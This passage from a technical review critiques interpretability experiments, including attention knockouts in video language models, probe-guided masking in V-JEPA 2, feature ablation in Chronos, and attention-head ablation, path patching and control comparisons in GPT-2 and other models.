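|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.2% | 76.9% | 63.1% | Layer 24 of 42 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.6% | 80.0% | 53.1% | Layer 47 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 68.1% | 68.1% | 49.4% | Layer 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 76.9% | 78.1% | 71.9% | Layer 17 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 77.5% | 74.4% | 57.5% | Layer 28 of 48 |

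Extending the block from half the layers to all of them changed the share of preserved answers by at most 3.1 percentage points, or five questions out of 160. This is the net change, so more than five individual answers may have changed. The researchers conclude that attention between frames matters only in the lower half of each model.

Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the lower half is blocked in both conditions. It shows that the upper half can't compensate for the blocked lower half, but attention between frames in the upper half might still matter when the lower half works normally. A direct test would block only the upper layers, as Shi and colleagues did from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They found no loss of accuracy, so the conclusion is probably right for the last third of that model, but the test should be repeated on the five models in the table.

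Most of the preserved answers were also wrong. The models answered only 7.5% to 20% of the questions correctly, and 49% to 72% of their answers stayed the same even when the text had no access to the video. The share of preserved answers shows where the models' choices depend on attention between frames, whether or not the models understood the video.

Accuracy is a more direct measure, but there is little data. Blocking the lower half of Gemma 4 26B-A4B reduced accuracy on temporal questions from 20% to 5%, as described earlier, or from 8 correct answers to 2. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If seven were lost and one gained, it would be about 7%. With all layers blocked, the number of correct temporal answers fell from 4 to 2 in Gemma 4 12B and from 3 to 2 in the larger Qwen model.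 Accuracy fell in all three models, but the counts are too small to estimate the size of the effect.

### When the block itself does the damage

Models never encounter these blocks in training, so they may fail for reasons other than the missing information. In Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, 60.0% of the answers stayed the same when the researchers isolated every frame from the text and from other frames in only the first four layers, but 71.9% stayed the same when they did this in all 36 layers. The longer block removes strictly more information, so missing information can't explain why the shorter one changed more answers.

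Blocking only one kind of attention in the four layers did much less damage than blocking both. Blocking attention between frames alone preserved 90.6% of the answers, and blocking attention between video and text alone preserved 82.5%. The researchers have not determined why the combination is so disruptive. Perhaps the later layers can't use vectors formed in such isolation, and attending to them does more harm than having no access to the video.

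Kim and colleagues had a useful control for this problem. They applied their nine-layer blocks both to a model trained only on images and to the same model after training on video. The blocks clearly harmed the video model but mostly left the image model's predictions unchanged, so the unfamiliar mask doesn't break this architecture by itself. The video model might still be more sensitive to unfamiliar masks, which one could test by blocking a similar number of connections within frames, in the same layers, and comparing the damage.

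Kim and colleagues tested only questions that their video model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Blocking attention between frames in the lower half of the model reduced accuracy by 18.0% to 60.8% across five kinds of question. The differences between these kinds are therefore more informative than the fact that accuracy fell for all five. They also tested the model with only the connections they had identified as important, blocking 58% of the attention connections, and it performed about as well as before.

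### Whether order comes from the mask or the positions

Results from one architecture may not apply to another. When Shi and colleagues reversed the frames but kept each frame's original position number, the probability of the correct answer fell by 15.45 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. Reversing only the position numbers lowered it by less than 2 points on every type of task. They conclude that the model gets the order of events mainly from its causal mask, which lets each frame attend only to earlier ones.

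Rahman repeated the first intervention on other models and checked whether each answer described the forward or the reversed event. Qwen3-VL, which has a causal mask, tended to describe the reversed event. Molmo2 described the forward event, although it received the frames in reverse order. When the position numbers matched the reversed frames, Molmo2 correctly described the clip as running backwards.

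Rahman presents Molmo2 as a counterexample to the mask explanation. Molmo2's architecture makes the result almost inevitable. Its video tokens can all attend to one another, so without position numbers their order would make no difference. If each frame keeps its number when the clip is reversed, the video tokens are practically the same input as in the forward clip, apart from timestamps and other text between the frames. Researchers should therefore check a model's attention mask before deciding what a reversed clip tests.

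### Frame-reversal drift

*Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* calls the change in each frame's vector when a clip runs backwards "matched-frame temporal drift". Measuring this drift requires no intervention inside the model, so it might reveal the important layers with less effort than a knockout.

The drift does reflect the architecture. Gemma 4 alternates five layers of local attention with one layer of global attention, and most frames are too far apart to interact in the local layers. In Gemma 4 12B, the drift jumped from 0.0015 to 0.0150 at layer 12, a global layer. Position information is available in the local layers too, so the jump is good evidence that attention between frames caused much of the change.

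But the same model's drift was largest at layer 47 of 48 (excluding the last layer), even though extending the knockout past the model's halfway point made almost no difference. Frames' vectors can differ greatly in layers where attention between frames is no longer needed.

The drift can also fall while the information remains. In Gemma 4 12B it dropped back to 0.0022 at layer 13. Drift compares the directions of whole vectors, so it shrinks if a layer adds a large component that is the same in both runs. A difference of length 1 is 20% of the length of a vector of length 5, but 2% of one of length 50. Shin and colleagues divide by the length of a growing vector, so this may also explain part of the decline they describe as fading. To test whether the information has disappeared, one can train a new probe in the later layers or patch the difference there.

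### Masking attention where a probe's accuracy jumps

Joseph and colleagues used pooled probes to choose which layers to block. At every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2, they trained linear probes on the average of all patches to classify clips as physically possible or impossible. Accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95% at roughly a third of each encoder's depth. The largest version of VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

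Probes for motion direction improved at about the same depth, as did probes that distinguished shuffled from normal clips. Probes for image classification and object counting showed no such jump, so the improvement isn't a general effect of depth. In V-JEPA 2 Large, however, pooled probes could partly recover direction in earlier layers by combining weak signals from many patches, while probes on single patches became reliable only between layers 7 and 8.

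Joseph and colleagues then masked attention to nearby tokens in the layers around the jump. V-JEPA 2 divided each of their clips into 8 time steps, each with a 14 by 14 grid of patches. The researchers blocked attention to tokens within a chosen distance in space, time or both, and scaled up the remaining attention weights to compensate. The table shows how well probes then predicted direction (1 is perfect), physical possibility (50% is chance) and the category of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

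| Attention blocked within | Direction ($R^2$) | Physical possibility | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 6 time steps | 0.80 | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| 13 patches and 6 time steps | Below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

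The experiment measured only probe scores, not how well V-JEPA 2 still did its own prediction task. The result is therefore evidence about which attention builds the information, not about whether the model uses it. If the probes were trained before the masking, a lower score could also mean that the information had moved to a different direction.

Attention to tokens that are close in space or time evidently matters for direction, and the damage doesn't simply depend on how much attention is missing. The three-step mask blocks about 69% of all token pairs, including those within the same time step, but the direction probe still reached 0.83. Blocking tokens within three patches or one time step removes only about 42% of the pairs, yet the score fell to 0.14.

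In the table, the three-step mask reduced the physics probe almost to chance but left most of the direction signal, while the combined small mask nearly eliminated direction and left the physics probe at 61.7%. Both tasks need local attention, but they seem to need different parts of it. This gives reason to doubt Joseph and colleagues' argument that direction and physical possibility depend on a shared mechanism in these layers.

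ImageNet is also a weak control for the temporal masks. Researchers usually give a photograph to a video encoder by repeating it in every frame. If Joseph and colleagues did this, masking nearby time steps left identical copies of the picture at more distant ones. A video task that depends on appearance, such as recognising a moving object's colour, would be a fairer comparison. The widest masks also hurt ImageNet performance, and they leave some tokens with nothing to attend to. With the six-step mask, only tokens in the first and last time steps can attend to any other tokens.

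The reported masks cover only the layers around the jump. To show that these layers are special, one would also have to apply the same masks to as many consecutive layers elsewhere in the encoder.

### Interpretable layers and important layers in Chronos

Layers that are easy to interpret are not necessarily the most important ones. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the interpretability and importance of layers in a large version of the forecasting model Chronos. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally ones that people can interpret.

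Mishra labeled a feature with a property, such as seasonality or a sudden shift in level, if the feature's activity correlated with that property in artificial data. Mishra then removed up to 64 features together at three points in the encoder and measured the forecasting error on real data.

| Encoder layer (numbered from 0) | Features with a label | Error at the start | Error with 64 features removed |
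|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 7.05 | 21.54 |
| 11 | 25.8% | 2.61 | 25.32 |
| 23 | 59.8% | 3.62 | 2.73 |

The last encoder layer had by far the most labeled features, but removing 64 of its features slightly improved the forecasts. The same procedure at the middle layer increased the error almost tenfold. A researcher who chose where to intervene by counting interpretable features would have started with the layer that had less effect on the forecasts.

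Mishra also removed features one at a time. All 392 removals increased the error, and Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested. That conclusion is doubtful for the last layer. In a larger test there, removing any one of 200 features increased the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. But removing all 200 together barely changed the error, from 3.59 to 3.58.

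The increase of 2.37 probably comes from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the original vector. Every removal replaced that vector with a reconstruction, but Mishra compared the result with a run that used the original. The proper baseline is a run with the full reconstruction and no features removed.

Reconstruction error is a less plausible explanation for the middle layer. The median increase in error there was 1.26, but one feature increased it by 38.61, so a few features seem to matter a great deal. The comparison covers only one collection of data, and 64 features are a small part of the 8,192 in each dictionary.

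### Combining a probe's curve with interventions

A pooled probe's curve shows the depth at which a property becomes decodable from the averaged embedding. Intervening on the model while it processes the same clips can show what produces the property and whether the model's answers depend on it. Suppose a probe for the direction in which a door moves improves sharply between layers 8 and 12. The researcher blocks attention between frames in those layers, retrains the probe on the new vectors, and records the model's answers to questions about the door's direction and colour.

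If the probe falls to chance and only the answers about direction get worse, those layers probably pass information between frames that the model needs to determine direction. If the probe fails but the answers stay correct, the model has another source for them. If the answers get worse but the probe still succeeds, its signal may not depend on comparing frames. The researcher should then look for the relevant information at individual positions, since averaging can hide it.

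This can tell network A from network B in the door example, because the block removes the signal from A and has no effect on B.

But a layer contains many heads, and the block affects all of them. Suppose that in a third network, head 2 does exactly what head 1 does in A, while head 1 writes nothing. The block removes the signal from both networks, and patching the residual stream after that layer also gives the same result in both. To find out which head is responsible, the researcher has to ablate the heads separately.

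## Ablating individual attention heads

In networks A and B from the door example, removing one head at a time shows whether head 1 or head 2 carries the signal. In a real model, removing almost any head changes the output a little, so the researcher also needs a way to tell an important head from an ordinary one. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Split the data in half before measuring anything.
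2. On the first half, replace the output of one head at a time, let the rest of the network run normally, and record how much the probability of the correct answer falls.
3. Rank the heads by this fall and select the top few.
4. On the second half, compare the selected heads' effect with that of randomly drawn heads and of other heads from the same layers.
5. Repeat the comparison on a task that doesn't need the ability in question, such as naming the door's colour.

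Huang ran a version of all five steps on GPT-2 small with 200 text-copying sequences like the earlier "apple river stone cloud" example, using half to select heads and half to test them. This took 199 seconds on one Apple M5 processor without a GPU, so the checks add very little work for a model of this size. Larger models need more runs, because each head requires its own pass over the data, and each run is slower.

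### Removing one head and nothing else

In GPT-2 small, each head first produces a vector of 64 numbers at every position. The layer joins the vectors of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection. If $z_i^{(h)}$ is head $h$'s vector at position $i$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of the matrix that multiplies it, the layer's attention output is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_i^{(h)}$$

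Each term is one head's contribution to the residual stream. Setting $z_i^{(h)}$ to zero removes head $h$'s term and leaves the other eleven unchanged.

A head has to be ablated before the output projection, because every number in the projection's output mixes all the heads. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers 3 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Setting the first head to zero before the projection changes the output to 1 and −1. Setting the first output number to zero after the projection gives 0 and 2, which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

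Huang found this mistake in an existing implementation, which zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. On the copying task, the effects it gave for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two versions had no head in common among their top five. The correlation is stronger evidence than the lack of overlap because it covers every head, while two lists of five heads drawn at random from 144 share none 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001.

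Researchers can easily miss this error because the wrong version also changes the model's output and produces a ranking. Huang's code therefore includes tests that are worth copying. They check that the ablation zeroes exactly the requested slice of the projection's input, that the rest stays unchanged, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output.

### Zero, the average, or a value from another input

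Suppose a head writes $10+s$ at the last frame, where $s$ is 1 if the door is closing and −1 if it is opening. Later layers use $s$ to answer the question, but they have also adapted to the constant 10, which the head writes for every clip.

Replacing the output with zero removes both parts. The model may then fail because the 10 is missing, even if it never used $s$. Zero ablation needs no reference data, and it directly tests whether the network can do without the head. But it can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Huang used only zero ablation and lists this as a limitation, so part of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar state.

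Replacing the output with its average over a balanced set of clips leaves the 10 and removes $s$. This is usually the better way to test whether the head carries information that varies between inputs. In research on time, the result also depends on which positions go into the average. If a head writes each frame's slot number, averaging over clips separately for each slot preserves that number, so the ablation removes nothing. Removing the number requires averaging over all slots as well.

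An average can still be unfamiliar to the network, since a head that only ever writes 11 or 9 never writes 10. An experiment on video tokens suggests that this can lower accuracy. In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the video tokens entering several models with an average taken over 10,000 images. They argued that this preserves the usual scale and distribution. In one version of the model LLaVA-OneVision, replacing 100, 500 or 900 randomly chosen tokens lowered accuracy on open questions by about 15 percentage points each time. If missing information had caused the loss, it should have grown with the number of tokens replaced. The unfamiliar vectors may have caused it instead, although the experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall.

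The third option is to replace the head's output with its output on another input. The head really produces each value inserted this way, and the choice of input determines what the experiment tests. A reversed copy of the same clip keeps the objects and changes the direction, so the head writes $10-s$. A randomly chosen clip may also change the objects, the lighting and many other things.

The size of the effect also depends on the choice of replacement. If the model relies entirely on this head for the direction, replacing the head's output with the average reduces accuracy to 50%, which is chance, while inserting its output from the reversed clip reduces accuracy to 0%. The head is equally important in both cases, so effects can be compared between heads only when the same kind of replacement was used. A head that matters under zero ablation but not under the other two probably supplies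 a constant that later layers depend on.

### Why accuracy can hide an effect

Accuracy can miss a moderate effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small predicted the correct word in 99.5% of Huang's copying examples. If removing a head lowered the probability of the correct word, "cloud", from 90% to 60%, it would still be the model's top prediction and accuracy wouldn't change. Accuracy would fall only if the effect were large enough to make another word more likely.

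The model got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so accuracy cannot show whether removing a head did any damage. If the removal cut the probability of a correct sum from 1% to 0.1%, the model would still answer incorrectly.

Huang therefore measured the average fall in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability:

$$\Delta_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n)-\log p_{-h}(y_n\mid x_n)\big]$$

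Here $y_n$ is the correct answer to example $x_n$, and $p_{-h}$ is the model's probability without head $h$. Natural logarithms give results in nats. The fall from 90% to 60% is 0.41 nats, and the fall from 1% to 0.1% is 2.3 nats.

For a question with two possible answers, one can measure the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. This difference helps to distinguish a loss of information about temporal direction from general disruption. For example, an ablation that disrupts the model generally may lower the log-probabilities of both "opening" and "closing" without changing the difference between them.

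### The controls on GPT-2

The five heads with the largest effects on the first half of the data had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the second half. An effect of that size would lower the geometric mean probability of the correct word from about 44% to about 29%.

Heads, like probe layers, can reach the top of a ranking by chance, so the test uses new data. Chance had little effect in this experiment, since the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. It could have a much larger effect in video studies with only 40 questions per group.

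Huang drew 1,000 sets of five random heads, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. The second control is needed because a head in the first layer can affect everything computed after it. The table gives effects in nats on the second half of the data, and the effect on copying minus the effect on arithmetic.

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
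| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Excess on copying, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Excess on copying, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

No control set in either model matched the selected heads' effect on copying (p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws). These heads matter more for copying than ordinary heads do. However, Huang removed the five heads one at a time, not together, and averaged the effects.

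In GPT-2 small, the evidence that the effect was specific to copying is weak. Ablating the heads affected copying by 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, but the effect on arithmetic was still about 0.273 nats, two thirds as large as the effect on copying. Random heads produced an equal or greater excess often enough to give p = 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the excess shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the effect appeared to be specific to copying (p = 0.001).

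Arithmetic is a poor control task for these models, though, because they can't do the additions and so have no ability for an ablation to damage. A fall in the probability of the correct sum may only mean that the model assigns less probability to numbers in general. A task that the models do well without copying would be a better control.

The positions of the heads are also evidence against reading the ranking as a circuit. Three of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first layer. In the standard account of copying, the second of two heads depends on information written by an earlier layer, so none of these three can be that head. They could do the first step, or they could do something that most text requires.

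### Heads for year-specific facts

The best-known claim about temporal heads concerns facts that change from year to year. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "In 2009, the name of the president of South Korea was". For each fact, they searched for the connections that contributed to the right answer using EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's contribution from gradients. The comparison prompts named a different year with a different correct answer, which helps isolate what depends on the year.

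They called a head temporal if it appeared in almost all the circuits for year-specific facts and in none for timeless facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. They then zeroed these heads and measured the probability the model gave to the right answer relative to the other candidates from the period. The table also shows scores on TriviaQA, a general quiz benchmark.

| Model | Temporal heads (layer.head) | Year-specific facts | Timeless facts | TriviaQA |
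|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 15.0 and 18.3 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 17.15 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.13 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The comparison with timeless facts helps check whether the effect is specific to year-specific facts, but the averages combine seven kinds of these. In Phi-3, nearly all of the fall came from one kind, national defence budgets, where the score dropped from 73.7% to 11.5%. The average for the other six kinds went from 29.1% to 28.4%, a change no larger than the one for timeless facts. This head seems to matter for defence budgets in this dataset, and there is little reason to call it a head for time in general. In Llama 2, about half of the fall came from questions about the highest-grossing film of the year.

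In some categories, scores were also too low before ablation to fall much. The questions on economic output covered 11 years, so a model that spread its probability evenly over 11 yearly figures would score about 9%. All three models scored between 9.6% and 12.2% before ablation, so an unchanged score after ablating a head is not evidence that the head is unimportant for these facts.

The tables compare each ablation only with the intact model, not with the removal of random heads. Year-specific questions may simply be easier to disturb. Their wrong answers are often close rivals, such as the previous president, so a small disturbance might shift more probability than it would on a question about fruit. Zeroing random heads from the same layers would test this.

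A second experiment by Park and colleagues did compare the temporal heads with every other head. They recorded a head's output on prompts where the model gave the right fact with high confidence, then added that output on prompts where it confused the year. In Llama 2, head 3 of layer 18 corrected the answer more often than any other head. The temporal head also did best in Qwen1.5, but the method hardly worked in Phi-3.

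There is reasonable evidence that these heads influence which year's fact Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 give. The experiments concern time as a concept in text, not the order of events.

### A search that found no temporal heads

In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) repeated the search on three newer models. They found temporal heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 of Gemma 2 2B, but no apparent ones in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B.

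Govindan and colleagues searched for circuits rather than zeroing the heads of these models one by one, and they found that no head passed a demanding rule. A head that processes years but also helps with timeless facts fails the rule by design, however much the model depends on it. The search method may also work less well on these models, in which several heads share the same keys and values. The original software didn't support this arrangement, so the team had to extend it. Park and colleagues had tried the method on a model of this kind, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found two temporal heads even though the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

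The null result is therefore good evidence against assuming that every language model has a few heads reserved for time, but not evidence that no head in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B matters for year-specific facts. To support that claim, one would have to ablate every head and find none whose removal hurt performance on those facts more than on others. Even then, several heads might serve the same function, so that removing any one has little effect.

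Models may also rely heavily on MLPs to process years. Govindan and colleagues used transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, they strongly inverted 31 features that responded to years in general. For questions about 2020, a score for how well the answers matched the expected ones fell from 0.908 to 0.381. Disrupting 31 random features lowered it only to 0.736. In Llama 3.2 1B, the score fell from 0.988 to 0.496, but a table that seems to report the random control shows 0.003, so the result in that model isn't evidence that the year features matter more than random ones.

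### Induction heads and retrieval by order

The heads in the copying example have a clearer connection to order, because they retrieve what came next. Researchers call the later of the two an induction head. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested how much such heads contribute when the text is meaningless. Each prompt repeated one token several times, with random tokens after each occurrence, and ended with that same token. They measured the probability of the tokens that had immediately followed the repeated token earlier.

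They ranked the heads of four language models by how strongly they showed the induction pattern and ablated the top 1, 10, 50 or 100. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from outside the top 100. Removing induction heads lowered the average probability more than removing random heads in 13 of the 16 comparisons, including all eight with 50 or 100 heads. The comparisons are not independent, because each larger set of top heads in a model includes the smaller ones.

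The median difference was 0.000035, and the largest was 0.000226, in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 heads removed. Absolute changes this small are hard to interpret without the starting probability. A fall from 0.0004 to 0.0002 halves the probability, while a fall from 0.5000 to 0.4998 barely changes it, yet both would appear in the table as 0.0002. The probabilities are bound to be low here, because several earlier tokens compete with one another and with at least tens of thousands of others in each model's vocabulary. Changes in log-probability would have shown the relative size of the effects.

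The direction of the result supports Bajaj and colleagues' conclusion that induction heads contribute to this kind of retrieval, most clearly in Llama. In that model, the effect grew steadily as the number of heads removed rose from 1 to 100, while removing 100 random heads did almost nothing. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the top 1 or 10 heads slightly raised the probability, so the evidence is weaker for that model.

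Bajaj and colleagues write that they set attention scores to zero, but it is also unclear whether they did this before or after the softmax. Zeroing the weights after the softmax removes the head's contribution entirely. Zeroing the scores before the softmax makes the head attend equally to every unmasked position, so it still outputs an average of their values.

The models also favoured some repetitions over others, depending on their position in the prompt. To show that induction heads cause this preference, the ablation would have to change the balance between early and late repetitions, not just lower their average probability.

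### A null result in a video generator

Some video models have separate attention heads for time. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, studied one such model, Open-Sora STDiT, which generates 16 frames by removing noise. Some of its heads attend only within a frame, so information can pass between frames only through its temporal heads, which attend across frames. The version used for the ablation has 448 temporal heads.

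Ha and colleagues followed each temporal head through training and scored how strongly it concentrated its attention on particular frames. If $p_t$ is the share of attention that goes to frame $t$, the score is the average of

$$1-\frac{-\sum_t p_t\log p_t}{\log 16}$$

A head scores 0 if it attends equally to all 16 frames and 1 if it attends to only one. In the run used for the ablation, the average score over all heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110 during training, while 16 heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488. The overall average alone would have hidden this rise, much as averaging over positions can hide a signal.

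The researchers then chose ten heads whose concentration had increased and wrote down their test before generating any videos. They zeroed the heads' outputs before the projection and generated videos for 32 prompts, using the same starting noise in each condition. As a control, they zeroed ten random heads. They expected zeroing the selected heads to increase warp error, which measures how poorly successive frames match after accounting for the estimated motion between them.

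| Condition | Warp error | Motion (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0285 | 3.549 |
| Ten selected heads removed | 0.0257 | 2.654 |
| Ten random heads removed | 0.0254 | 3.227 |

The error fell slightly in both cases, and tests for an increase gave p = 0.983 against the intact model and p = 0.939 against the random heads. But warp error was positively correlated with the amount of movement (about 0.91), so an ablation that made the videos more static would look like an improvement. Ha and colleagues conclude that the experiment neither establishes nor refutes a role for these heads.

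Two further reasons support that conclusion. First, removing the selected heads reduced motion by 25%, compared with 9% for the random control heads, but this difference is only suggestive, not conclusive (p = 0.062). Second, the selected heads came from layer 8 on average and the control heads from layer 15, so even a real difference might reflect the selected heads' earlier position in the network.

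The selection rule is also a doubtful way to find heads that carry information between frames. A head that attends only to its own frame has highly concentrated attention but brings in nothing from other frames. In this run, the researchers examined the attention patterns of 13 selected heads, and six attended mostly to their own frame. A better test would select heads by how much they draw from other frames and use prompts that specify a direction of motion, such as a door closing. The researchers could then count how often the generated door moves the wrong way.

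### Amplifying heads that attend to many frames

*CircuitProbe* uses nearly the opposite rule. Zhang and colleagues looked for heads in video language models that give enough attention to the video, spread it over several frames, and include frames that are far apart. They measured the spread by the effective number of frames:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2}$$

With 16 frames, this measure is 16 for a head that attends to all of them equally and 1 for a head that attends to only one. The heads that score highest on it score lowest on Ha and colleagues' measure, although both papers associate their heads with specialization for time.

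A head that attends to many frames isn't necessarily good at detecting their order, since one that attends equally to every frame has the same limitations as a pooled embedding.

Zhang and colleagues kept these heads and multiplied their outputs by a constant before the projection, in one group of layers at a time. They tested the models on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about short videos. The table shows accuracy for the last two groups of layers, where they expected the largest benefit.

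| Model | Frames | Unchanged | Layers 20–25 amplified | Layers 25–30 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 | 74.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, video-trained | 16 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, video-trained | 32 | 72.2% | 72.6% | 72.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, image-trained | 16 | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, image-trained | 32 | 63.6% | 62.6% | 63.2% |

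The full results don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the improvements as consistent. Across all six groups of layers, amplification raised accuracy in 12 of 36 settings, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in 8. In the image-trained model, amplifying the late layers always reduced accuracy.

The gain of 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL is the largest of the 36. Every score in the full results is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests the test had 500 questions. If so, the gain is 12 more correct answers. The largest of 36 differences will usually look impressive even if most of them are noise, so this setting needs a test on new questions.

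A control with random heads makes the Qwen2.5-VL result more credible. Amplifying the selected heads gave 75.2% with 16 frames and 75.5% with 32, while amplifying random heads gave 73.2% and 74.2%, slightly below the unchanged model. Amplifying heads that met only two of the three criteria brought almost no benefit.

However, one criterion is impossible to meet as published. It requires the standard deviation of a head's attention over time to be at least 0.8, on a scale where the first frame is 0 and the last is 1. A standard deviation on that scale can't exceed 0.5, so the threshold must use another scale, perhaps percentiles. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the code or the list of heads.

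If the improvement holds up, it will show that stronger output from these heads can help Qwen2.5-VL answer such questions. It won't show that the model normally depends on them, for the same reason that successful steering doesn't show that a model uses a direction in ordinary runs. The missing experiment would replace the same heads' outputs with their averages and compare how much performance drops on questions about order and questions about colour, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

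## Going from important heads to a circuit

Ablating heads one at a time can give the same results whether the important heads form a chain or work in parallel. Suppose this method identifies six heads in a video language model whose removal makes the model confuse opening doors with closing ones. Early heads might find the door, a middle head might compare its position across frames, and a late head might copy the result to the question. Alternatively, all six might make the same comparison without using one another's output.

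To call the six heads a circuit, the researcher has to find out which heads use the output of which others. The six heads must also produce the behaviour when the rest of the network can't contribute, and each must be necessary. The account of the circuit should also predict results on clips that weren't used to find it.

### Which head feeds which

Path patching tests a link between two heads. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so its effect can travel by any route. Path patching changes the output for only one receiver. Suppose we suspect that head S in layer 6 feeds head T in layer 9, and we have a clip of a closing door and a reversed copy:

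1. Run both clips and record the output of every component.
2. In T's input on the forward clip, replace S's output with its output on the reversed clip. Leave everything else in that input unchanged.
3. Compute T's new output.
4. Run the forward clip again with this new output in place of T's normal one, and measure how far the answer moves towards "opening".

Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so step 2 only requires a subtraction and an addition:

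$$\tilde x_T = x_T - a_S^{\text{fwd}} + a_S^{\text{rev}}$$

If the answer changes, T reads something from S and passes on a result that affects the answer. If it doesn't change, S and T may still both be important, but S affects the answer by another route, perhaps through an MLP in layer 7.

T computes queries, keys and values from its input, and one can patch each separately. In the earlier "apple river stone cloud" example, the first head's output determines which position the second head attends to, so it should matter mainly through the second head's keys. Knowing only that both heads are important is not enough to predict this.

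In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) used a looser version on a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. They restored one head's normal output in a run on corrupted input, let the layers in between respond, and measured how much a later head's output changed. The link can therefore pass through other components. The size of the change also doesn't show whether it affects the classification, and testing that requires something like step 4.

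For single heads, they measured the effect on the classification with a recovery score:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct class. A score of 1 means the patch restores the normal result, and 0 means it changes nothing. The score is easy to interpret only if corruption lowers $m$. In their data, corruption slightly raised $m$ on average, which reversed the sign of the denominator. With reversed video, the denominator will be close to zero for any clip that looks much the same in both directions. It is better to exclude such clips before computing the score.

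### Whether the chosen heads are enough

Rai and Ganguly also tested whether six of the model's 16 heads were sufficient for the task. The six kept 97.3% of the full model's AUC, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and the maximum is 1, so six heads that did no better than guessing would still have kept at least half of the full model's AUC.

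The six heads did better than about 96% of randomly chosen sets of six. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, so roughly 320 sets should do at least as well. The experiment is good evidence that six heads can perform most of the computation, but weak evidence that these particular six are necessary.

### When heads can replace each other

Suppose two heads each write the door's direction $s$ at the last frame, with $s = 1$ for closing and $s = -1$ for opening. A later layer adds the two outputs to get $2s$ and answers according to its sign. Ablating either head alone leaves $s$, which has the same sign, so every answer stays the same. Ablating both leaves zero, and the model has to guess. Ranking heads by how much ablating each one alone lowers accuracy would put these two at the bottom.

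To detect this, one can compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

$$I = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

In this example, removing either head alone doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 50 points, so $I = 50$. Suppose instead that one head supplies the door's angle in an early frame, the other supplies its angle in a late frame, and neither angle alone reveals the direction. Removing either head then lowers accuracy by 50 points, as does removing both, so $I = -50$. A positive value suggests that the heads can replace each other, while a negative value suggests that they contribute to the same computation.

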